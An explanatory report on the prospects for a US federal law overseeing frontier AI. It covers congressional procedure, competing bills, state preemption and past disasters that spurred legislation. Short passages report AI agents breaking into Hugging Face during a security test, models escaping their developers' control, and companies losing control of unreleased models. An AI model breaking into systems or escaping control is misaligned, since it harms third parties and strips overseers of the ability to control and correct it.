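# When might the United States Congress pass a law overseeing frontier AI?

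## What would count as a frontier AI oversight law, and what must a bill get past?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The frontier moves as models improve, so any rules for it must define which models they cover. Bills in Congress often do this by the amount of computing power used to train a model. The Trump administration's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A very large model that was poor at hacking could therefore exceed a computing threshold and still fall outside the order.

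A frontier AI oversight law is a federal statute that puts at least one binding safety duty on developers of frontier AI models. The duty might be to test a model before release, hire outside auditors, report serious incidents to the government, or hold back a model that fails a standard. A statute that required only incident reports would count, though it would be far weaker than a licensing system.

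Congress has not passed such a law. On December 4, 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious frontier AI bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all still proposals and one only a discussion draft. Congress was then in its lame duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January, and could still add frontier AI provisions to another bill. Any bill that does not become law before the new Congress begins lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

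### What does not count

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* is a forecasting question about whether Congress would regulate AI before 2026, and its written rules provide a useful test. To count, a statute had to name AI explicitly, create binding requirements and go beyond general technology regulation. Research funding, study committees, non-binding guidelines and general privacy laws did not qualify. This test is looser than the definition of an oversight law because it also accepts a ban on a particular use of AI. For example, a statute forbidding employers to screen job applicants with AI would meet the test without imposing any safety duty on frontier developers.

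Four things often pass for an oversight law in news coverage and political argument.

Congress could pass a statute that only preempts state law, meaning that it uses federal authority to displace state rules. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers circulated language in November 2025 that would have blocked states from enforcing their AI laws. Such a statute would remove duties that states had imposed, although a headline writer could fairly call it a national AI law. Developers would owe the federal government nothing new unless Congress added duties of its own.

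A law against a single harm also would not count as frontier AI oversight. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. It is binding, deals with AI, and passed both chambers. But its duties concern what people publish, so a company could train and release a dangerous model without violating it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative excluded the act because it does not directly regulate AI systems or their development.

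Executive orders are harder to classify because they can change how companies behave. The June 2026 order told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. CBS News reported in August that the framework was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The administration may be stricter in practice than the order's text. Hashim and colleagues describe one of the new bills, which would require approval before a model's release, as effectively a formal version of the administration's current approach. But a president can drop a practice or an order without asking Congress. Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order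 on his first day back in office, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

Voluntary agreements come closest to an oversight law in content. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, outside audits, and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing them, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). On December 3 the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on dates for four goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding. The companies are to hire external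 auditors by December 31, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. A company that misses the December date faces no legal penalty, but the same promises would become an oversight law if Congress wrote them into a statute with penalties.

### The ordinary route and its vote counts

A bill becomes law when the House and the Senate approve identical text and the president accepts it, or when both chambers override a veto. The thresholds in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The last column assumes every seat is filled and every member votes.

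| Step | Vote required | Number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Committee sends the bill to its chamber | Majority of the committee | Varies by committee |
| House passes it under a special rule | Majority for the rule, then for the bill | 218 of 435 |
| House passes it under suspension of the rules | Two-thirds | 290 of 435 |
| Senate ends debate (cloture) | Three-fifths | 60 of 100 |
| Senate passes it | Majority | 51 of 100 |
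| Both chambers agree on one text | Majority in each, often after another cloture vote | 218 and, in practice, 60 |
| Congress overrides a veto | Two-thirds in each chamber | 290 and 67 |

**Committee.** In the House, the Speaker refers a new bill to every committee with jurisdiction over any part of it. The Senate normally refers a bill to one committee. Committees receive many more bills than they can study, and the chair picks the few that get attention. In a meeting called a markup, members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win, so the chair decides the fate of most bills before that stage. In September 2026 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said his committee was working toward a possible AI markup but asked whether it could reach bipartisan agreement,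 according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

**House floor.** The majority party's leaders largely decide what the House votes on. Most bills go through "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and requires two-thirds of those voting. For a contested bill, the leaders use the Rules Committee, where majority members outnumber the minority nine to four. The committee writes a special rule setting the terms of debate, and the House votes first on the rule and then on the bill, each of which needs a majority. A united majority party can therefore pass a bill without minority votes, and a Speaker who dislikes a bill can usually keep it off the floor. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that AI companies could "self-regulate".

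**Senate floor.** Opponents of a bill can filibuster it, which means extending debate, or threatening to, so that no final vote takes place. Ending debate requires a procedure called cloture, which takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill. Sixteen senators sign a cloture motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If it succeeds, no more than 30 further hours of consideration remain, and the final vote then takes only a majority. Opponents can also slow a bill, because the motion to take it up is itself open to debate and often needs its own cloture vote. Floor time is scarce enough that leaders may decline to spend a week on a bill even when they think they have the 60 votes.

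**Both chambers must pass the same text.** If their versions differ, they can send amendments back and forth until one accepts the other's text, or they can appoint a conference committee to negotiate a compromise. The compromise needs a majority of the House negotiators and a majority of the Senate negotiators. Neither chamber can amend it, and senators can filibuster it.

**The president** has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If he does nothing, it becomes law, except in some circumstances when Congress has adjourned. That exception may apply to a bill that reaches him at the very end of a Congress.

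Veto overrides are rare, so Congress usually adjusts a bill beforehand to suit the president. With his consent, a bill needs 218 representatives and 60 senators. Overriding his veto takes 290 and 67, or 72 more votes in the House but only seven more in the Senate. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that AI bills in the Congress that begins in January 2027 will have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would welcome that constraint, but the point about the veto holds regardless of one's view of the policy.

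### Shortcuts

*Unanimous consent* is the fastest way through the Senate. A senator asks the chamber to take up or pass a bill, and it does so at once unless at least one senator objects. Objectors often don't need to come to the floor, because leaders who learn of an objection in advance don't make the request. Senators call this a hold. A bill letting the government block the release of a commercial product is unlikely to pass this way, because at least one senator would probably object.

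House members can use a *discharge petition* to get around a Speaker or committee chair who opposes a bill. *Discharge Procedure in the House*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes the process as difficult by design and says the bill must first have been in committee for 30 legislative days. Then 218 members, a majority of the whole House, must sign the petition. The House clerk publishes the names and updates them daily (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so a member of the majority party who signs defies the leadership in public. Members must wait at least seven legislative days after the last signature before offering the motion to discharge the committee, and they cannot offer it in the last six days of a session (Congressional Research Service, 2026). These waiting periods rule out a discharge petition for a bill introduced in December 2026.

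Discharge petitions rarely succeeded in the past. Exiled Policy's *The Discharge Petition Process Is a Way to Break the Legislative Logjam* counts two successes from 2001 through 2022: the 2002 campaign finance bill, which became law, and a 2015 bill to renew the Export-Import Bank, which passed the House. Petitions have succeeded more often since then. JD Supra's *Discharge Petition* lists 15 in the Congress that began in January 2025 and names four that reached 218 signatures, on subjects from proxy voting for new parents to health insurance tax credits. Bloomberg Government's *Forced House Votes Take Off as Rank-and-File Flex Their Power* (2025) cites the vote to release the Jeffrey Epstein files as proof that such successes are no longer flukes. A narrow House majority helps because a petition then needs only a few defectors to succeed. But a successful petition only forces a vote in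 the House, and the bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

*Attachment to a must-pass bill* is the route for measures that could not get floor time alone. Sponsors put their text into legislation that leaders expect to enact anyway, most often the annual defense authorization. The larger bill faces the same thresholds as any other, but members who dislike the addition must vote against the whole bill to stop it. House rules require amendments to stay on the subject of the bill unless a special rule waives the requirement; Senate rules are mostly looser. Above all, sponsors need the agreement of the few leaders and committee chairs who negotiate the final text. Those negotiators want their bill to pass, so they have a strong reason to drop an addition that could lose it votes or provoke a veto.

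*Budget reconciliation* is poorly suited to passing an oversight law. This special procedure limits Senate debate on certain budget bills, so that 51 votes are enough. But under the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its policy. A duty to test models or report incidents is clearly open to this objection. Setting aside an objection under the Budget Act may take three-fifths of all senators, as Oleszek (2008) explains, which would put the sponsors back at 60 votes. They could recast the duty as a tax or as a condition on federal money, but either version would give developers a financial reason to test instead of requiring them to.

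### Floors and ceilings

Much of the bargaining over those 60 votes concerns what happens to state law. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have already passed laws on frontier models. A federal statute could set a floor, which would let states keep stricter rules, or a ceiling, which would forbid them.

Suppose a developer sells its model in two states. The first requires a report within three days of any serious safety incident, and the second requires a yearly outside audit. Congress then passes a law that requires incident reports within 15 days and doesn't mention audits. If the law is a floor, the developer must still report within three days in the first state and pay for the audit in the second. If it is a ceiling that covers both subjects, the developer has 15 days everywhere and can cancel the audit. The company would then follow one set of rules instead of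 different rules in each state, but residents of both states would have less protection than before.

That is why the same clause can win a bill some supporters and lose it others. An earlier House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call reported that this put off some safety advocates and Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, so a trade is possible if the standard is strong. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in December would displace stronger state laws.

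### Four proposed triggers

No frontier AI bill has yet had the votes it needs, but four developments might change that. A major incident could do enough visible harm that opposing a law becomes politically risky for members of Congress and the president. Conflicting state laws could lead AI companies to ask Congress for a single federal rule. A change of party control would put people who may want a bill in charge of the committees and the House schedule. Public opinion could become strong enough that members fear their voters more than their party's leaders or donors.

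## What would the leading bills do, and where do they conflict?

As of December 2026, most of the main frontier AI bills would have someone outside the company examine the most capable models, and most would let the government stop a model it judges too dangerous. Their sponsors disagree about who should examine the models, how easily officials should be able to stop a release, and whether states may go further. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the best place to start because its sponsors have published three versions, and each change shows what they were bargaining over.

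### The FRONTIER Act

The bill began as part of a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published on June 4 with two more members from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page text that also covered the workforce and sharing information about cyber threats. The draft's main safety duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have to publish a framework explaining how they measure and manage catastrophic risks, and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations.

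Seven weeks later the same six members introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred it on July 23 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

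Duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments by the time it released the model. It would also report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. These include theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, and loss of control of the model.
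- A large developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million. It would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had done so.
- A very large developer has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion over the same period. It would also hire an independent verification organization, a private body with a Commerce Department license, which would report on the company at least every six months.

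The auditor and the verifier have different jobs. Suppose a company's framework promises to test once a year whether its models can help someone make a biological weapon. If the company runs that test, it passes the audit, but the verifier could still conclude that one test a year is too few.

The verifier would judge safeguards adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $1 billion a year (0.001 × $1 trillion). If its expected benefits were $50 billion a year, it would pass on a simple reading of the test. A regulator who had to keep the chance of disaster below a fixed limit might reject it. The Commerce Department could set stricter minimum requirements for these assessments, so the test's effect would depend heavily on the regulations.

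Commerce could also raise the computing and spending thresholds, but not lower them. If better training methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover that model.

Soon after the bill appeared, one of its sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, was asking for a September markup and new language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test.

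### The other proposals

Two more bills appeared late in the year. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote the MONITOR Act, the bill that would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues consider these two the strongest and most comprehensive bills to date, and a revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

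In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, negotiated over a different draft, but their talks collapsed in September and they never published a text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The draft would have imposed a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked certain unsafe models, and companies could have challenged those decisions in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

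Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that released such a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill requires participation before release but doesn't set a standard that models must meet. It leaves that standard to a later Congress, which would receive a plan from the department for permanent oversight.

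Several bills are narrower. The Lieu–Moran bill and one from Senator Kennedy concern a "kill switch", a way to shut down a dangerous system. Another Senate bill would create an AI Safety Board and provide for 45 days of access to a model before its release. A shutdown requirement helps after someone notices that something has gone wrong, while early access gives officials a chance to find the problem before release.

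The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalize existing AI. A company could comply with the FRONTIER Act by managing its risks well, but the ban would apply to a system however thoroughly it had been tested.

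| Proposal | Whom it covers | Main requirement | Enforcement | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Mainly developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Public safety frameworks and private verification | U.S. and state attorneys general; up to $1 million a day | Blocks state laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger developers | Incident reports, frameworks, audits and licensed verifiers | Commerce can suspend a model; U.S. and state attorneys general can sue | Permanently blocks state rules on three safety subjects |
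| FRONTIER Act (revised, November 2026) and SAFE AI Act (draft) | Advanced AI models | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | Government can block dangerous models | Keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI models | Approval before release | New Commerce regulator | Keeps stronger state laws |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft (reported) | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Duty of care against catastrophic risks | Government can block a model; the company can go to court | Overrides state AI laws |
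| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Federal testing before release | Energy Department program; at least $1 million a day | No preemption clause |

### How the preemption clause changed

The June draft's three-year block covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, so states could still have regulated how people use AI. According to a document from Trahan's office cited by Roll Call, the clause would displace a California law on disclosing training data, part of another California law on watermarks, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

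The preemption clause lost the draft support among groups that wanted federal regulation. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. The consumer group Public Knowledge also opposed it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry and labor groups too, so preemption had not secured the industry's backing.

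In July the sponsors narrowed the clause to disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their authority over child safety, consumer protection, privacy and their own purchases of AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause was aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

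But the sponsors also dropped the three-year limit. California would probably have kept its training-data law under the July bill, but it would have lost the core of its frontier safety law permanently unless Congress acted again. For a state legislator who cared mainly about catastrophic risk, the July clause was worse than the June clause in that respect.

The narrower version still won supporters. Public Knowledge switched sides and called the bill the best proposal so far, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, though he expected passing it to be a "heavy lift". His comment appears in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, also from Trahan's office, a collection of praise that the sponsor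 selected, though several of the people in it also asked for changes. ARI remained unhappy, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the remaining preemption and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

One requested change, from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies AI auditing, was to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. The July text has no such delay. If the bill had become law on January 1, 2027, states would have had to stop enforcing the affected rules that day. Commerce would have had until June 30 to set up incident reporting, and developers would have had until January 2028 to publish their frameworks. Verification would have started even later, because the largest developers would have had a year to hire a verifier after Commerce licensed the first one able to take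 on the work.

On September 16, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for minimum federal standards that states could exceed. Public Knowledge signed the letter, even though it had endorsed the July bill. The groups did not want weaker federal laws to replace strong state ones.

Trahan moved in that direction on November 19, when she released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service). The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

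The revision answers the main objection of ARI and its allies, but Trahan may lose Republican support over it. Her office announced the updated bill as hers, and it is unclear whether Obernolte or the other Republican sponsors accept it. The change could trouble some Democrats too, because a floor can't guarantee uniform standards. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the July bill, praised that version for setting uniform standards in place of fifty different ones.

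The case for a ceiling is strongest where state rules differ without making anyone safer. If three states require the same incident report on three different forms, the company spends more and the public learns nothing extra. A strict state can also in effect set policy for the whole country, because developers rarely build a separate model for each state. Supporters of a floor reply that AI changes faster than Congress acts. Carson argues that states have been the backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. A permanent ceiling would keep states from filling that role if a new danger emerged.

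Under one possible compromise, federal law would displace a state duty only after an equivalent federal duty took effect, and only for a few years. That would meet the timing objection and bring back the June draft's time limit. Democrats would still have to give up some state power, and Republicans would have to accept that states might get it back.

### How easily could the government stop a model?

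The MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the government approved it, while the July FRONTIER Act would let them release it unless the Secretary of Commerce found an "imminent catastrophic risk". This difference matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff, because MONITOR would then delay safe models and FRONTIER would allow dangerous ones to be released.

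Supporters of requiring approval before release argue that some mistakes are hard to undo. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and a later order can't retrieve the copies. Opponents worry that requiring approval would cause delays and let officials control what companies build. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the FRONTIER Act for avoiding what he called micromanagement of model development.

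The FRONTIER Act would still give the Secretary considerable emergency power. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, without warning if the danger left no time for it. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding based on current facts. Courts could not review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could face up to 10 years in prison.

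These orders could also cover development and use inside the company. A power over public release alone would not cover models that cause harm before their developers sell them. The September coalition similarly asked for evaluations before companies deploy models internally. It said companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

The July bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but a president who now relies on informal pressure would have to meet a legal standard and defend the decision in court. This could make the bill harder to accept, even for a White House that wants to stop dangerous models.

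A weak power to block releases could therefore be worse than none if it replaced stronger powers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, made this criticism of a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, saying it would arguably make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

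### Who should test the models?

The senators negotiating in September disagreed over this too. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. The July FRONTIER Act relies mainly on private verifiers, which the government licenses but the developer chooses and pays.

The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), which Rep. Lori Trahan's office wrote for the June draft, defends private verifiers as more agile than a federal regulator. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organization that promotes this model, argues that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. He thinks competing verifiers would keep improving their methods, while rules Congress wrote would go out of date.

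Verifiers might be lenient to keep their customers. If two hold licenses and one is known for finding fewer problems, a developer has an incentive to hire that one. The July bill has some protections against this. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and would send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time. Commerce could order an extra assessment. It would also have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

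The sponsors also gave verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe. People who were seriously injured, or the families of those who died, could sue only for willful misconduct and would need clear and convincing evidence. Few private firms could afford to pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so without immunity there might be no verifiers to hire. But immunity also means a careless verifier risks little beyond losing its license.

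The September coalition wanted the government to write the safety standards and require independent audits. Private verifiers could meet those demands if officials set the tests and assigned a verifier to each company. Developers would then no longer choose their own verifiers, removing the main reason to doubt the verifiers' independence.

### Fines or a duty of care?

The July FRONTIER Act would mostly punish failures to follow procedure. A very large developer could owe $1 million a day for refusing to hire a verifier, withholding records or ignoring a report. But a developer that cooperated fully would not be fined just because the verifier found its safeguards inadequate. The verifier would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce if the danger was imminent. Otherwise, the main pressure on the developer would come from the published findings.

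The fines are also small for the companies that would pay them. A year-long violation would cost at most $365 million, while a company must spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years to count as very large.

A duty of care, as in the Senate draft, would reach further. A company that followed every listed procedure could still break the law if it ignored a danger that the list left out. Supporters want this because Congress can't foresee every way a model might cause harm. Developers could reasonably object that they might not learn what the duty required until a court ruled against them after an accident. Reuters did not report who could have sued under the Senate draft. This matters because a company would face far fewer cases if only the attorney general could enforce the duty than if every injured person could sue.

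The July bill would leave in place general state laws that do not target AI developers, so injured people could probably still sue a developer for negligence. The bill would not give them any new right to sue.

### Which agency should be in charge?

The Commerce Department is the most common choice to oversee frontier AI. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates AI models, and the June draft would have given the center a permanent legal basis and let it pay technical experts above the usual federal scale. Cruz's committee oversees the department, so a bill that put the work elsewhere could lose the support of the chair best placed to advance the bill.

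Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Its staff have long experience with classified work and with weapons that a model might help someone build. They have less experience with consumer products, and an agency built around secrecy might publish less about what it finds.

Giving either department the final say also gives it to the president's appointees. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official in charge of AI security and could overrule that official on emergency orders. State attorneys general could counter weak enforcement by asking for companies' safety reports and suing over violations of the reporting, audit and verification duties. Trahan's office argues that this keeps the federal government from being a single point of failure. But a state's lawsuit would pause while the U.S. attorney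 general pursued the same violations, and only the U.S. attorney general could go to court to enforce an emergency order.

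## Do disasters make Congress regulate?

Congress passed several of the main American safety laws within months of a disaster. After other disasters, some deadlier, it held hearings but changed the law little. Political scientists have spent four decades trying to explain why only some "focusing events" (sudden, visible harms that draw attention to a problem) lead to legislation.

### What the theories predict

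The best-known account comes from John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed health and transport specialists in Washington for a book published in 1984. Kingdon described three largely independent streams in politics. The problem stream holds the conditions that people think the government should fix. The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists may refine for years before anyone else takes an interest. The politics stream includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when the three come together, and it soon closes. A serious AI incident would add to the problem stream. The FRONTIER Act is already in the policy stream, and whether 60 senators would vote for it depends on the politics stream.

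Kingdon thought a disaster needed "accompaniments" to produce a law, such as ideas already in circulation or similar events close together (Birkland 2019, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*). A second accident can make the first look like part of a trend rather than a fluke. All the transport specialists who mentioned aviation accidents to Kingdon did so in 1979, after a midair collision over San Diego and a crash in Chicago within a few months of each other.

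A disaster can also get Congress's attention without producing the votes to pass a law. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes later work that splits Kingdon's window in two. During an "agenda window", advocates connect a problem to a proposal. During a "decision window", they try to get the proposal adopted, and vetoes and the number of seats each party holds start to matter.

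Thomas Birkland, who has studied disasters since the 1990s, defines focusing events more narrowly than Kingdon does. A potential focusing event is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell until afterwards how much attention one will attract. His early work looked for effects in the two years after an event. An event's effect depends partly on whether organized groups are ready to use it and how clear the cause of the harm is.

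Birkland now doubts his earlier view that a disaster narrows the argument by exposing its own causes. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which were easy to legislate. The Patriot Act, which followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, consisted largely of police and intelligence powers that its supporters had wanted for years. Birkland suggests that too precise a diagnosis can hurt a bill's chances, because it leaves less room for compromise and gives threatened groups a reason to resist.

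In Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, a small community of specialists and interest groups controls most subjects most of the time, and policy changes little for long periods. They call this arrangement a policy monopoly when one interest dominates it. The community's control depends on a favorable public image of the subject, such as the view of nuclear power as cheap, modern energy. If that image worsens, outsiders get involved, the subject moves to Congress and the president, and policy can change quickly. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, compare this to dropping sand on a pile, where most grains do nothing and then one sets off a landslide. For example, federal spending on crime doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, after years of rising crime, urban disorder and press coverage. If the theory is right,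 the size of the latest event doesn't reliably predict the size of the law.

In all three accounts, attention alone is not enough to make Congress regulate. Kingdon's followers would also check whether a bill was ready, Birkland's whether organized groups were prepared to use the harm to push for a law, and Baumgartner and Jones's whether the industry had already begun to lose its political protection.

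### Disasters that led to laws

In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid version of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The law did not require safety tests, and the company had tested only the product's flavor, appearance and fragrance. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that more than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that the product contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to seize them.

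A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stalled in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *Part II*, a history of the agency. Industry fought it hard at first, but the two sides had settled most of their disputes by 1937. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the law on June 25, 1938, eight and a half months after doctors first reported deaths to the American Medical Association.

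**Thalidomide, 1962.** Senator Estes Kefauver, a Democrat, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. He was mainly interested in high prices and misleading advertising. Drug companies, doctors' groups and members of his own party opposed his bill. Meanwhile, thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave pregnant women for morning sickness, was causing severe birth defects abroad. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it for sale in the United States because the company's safety data were too weak.

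In July 1962 Kefauver told the press about thalidomide to revive a bill he thought was losing momentum, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Americans then learned that the manufacturer had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for trials, and that about 20,000 patients had taken them. The drug was tied to seventeen births of deformed infants in the United States. Both chambers passed the revised bill unanimously on October 2, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later, less than three months after Kefauver went to the press (FDA, *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*).

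Kefauver gave up part of his bill to get it passed that quickly. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that Congress removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition. The final law required companies to prove that drugs work and tightened the rules on trials.

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been trying for 14 years to pass an oil spill liability law, and the House had passed versions in five earlier Congresses. The main dispute was over preemption, or whether federal law would displace state spill programs. *In the Wake of the Exxon Valdez*, an analysis of the eventual law, describes preemption as an "insurmountable obstacle" before the accident.

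The spill broke that deadlock in the states' favor. In November 1989 the House, which had usually been friendlier to the oil companies than the Senate had been, voted to let states keep stricter laws. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* attributed the change partly to the spill, which appeared to have weakened the industry's influence. The House then passed its version of the bill 375–5.

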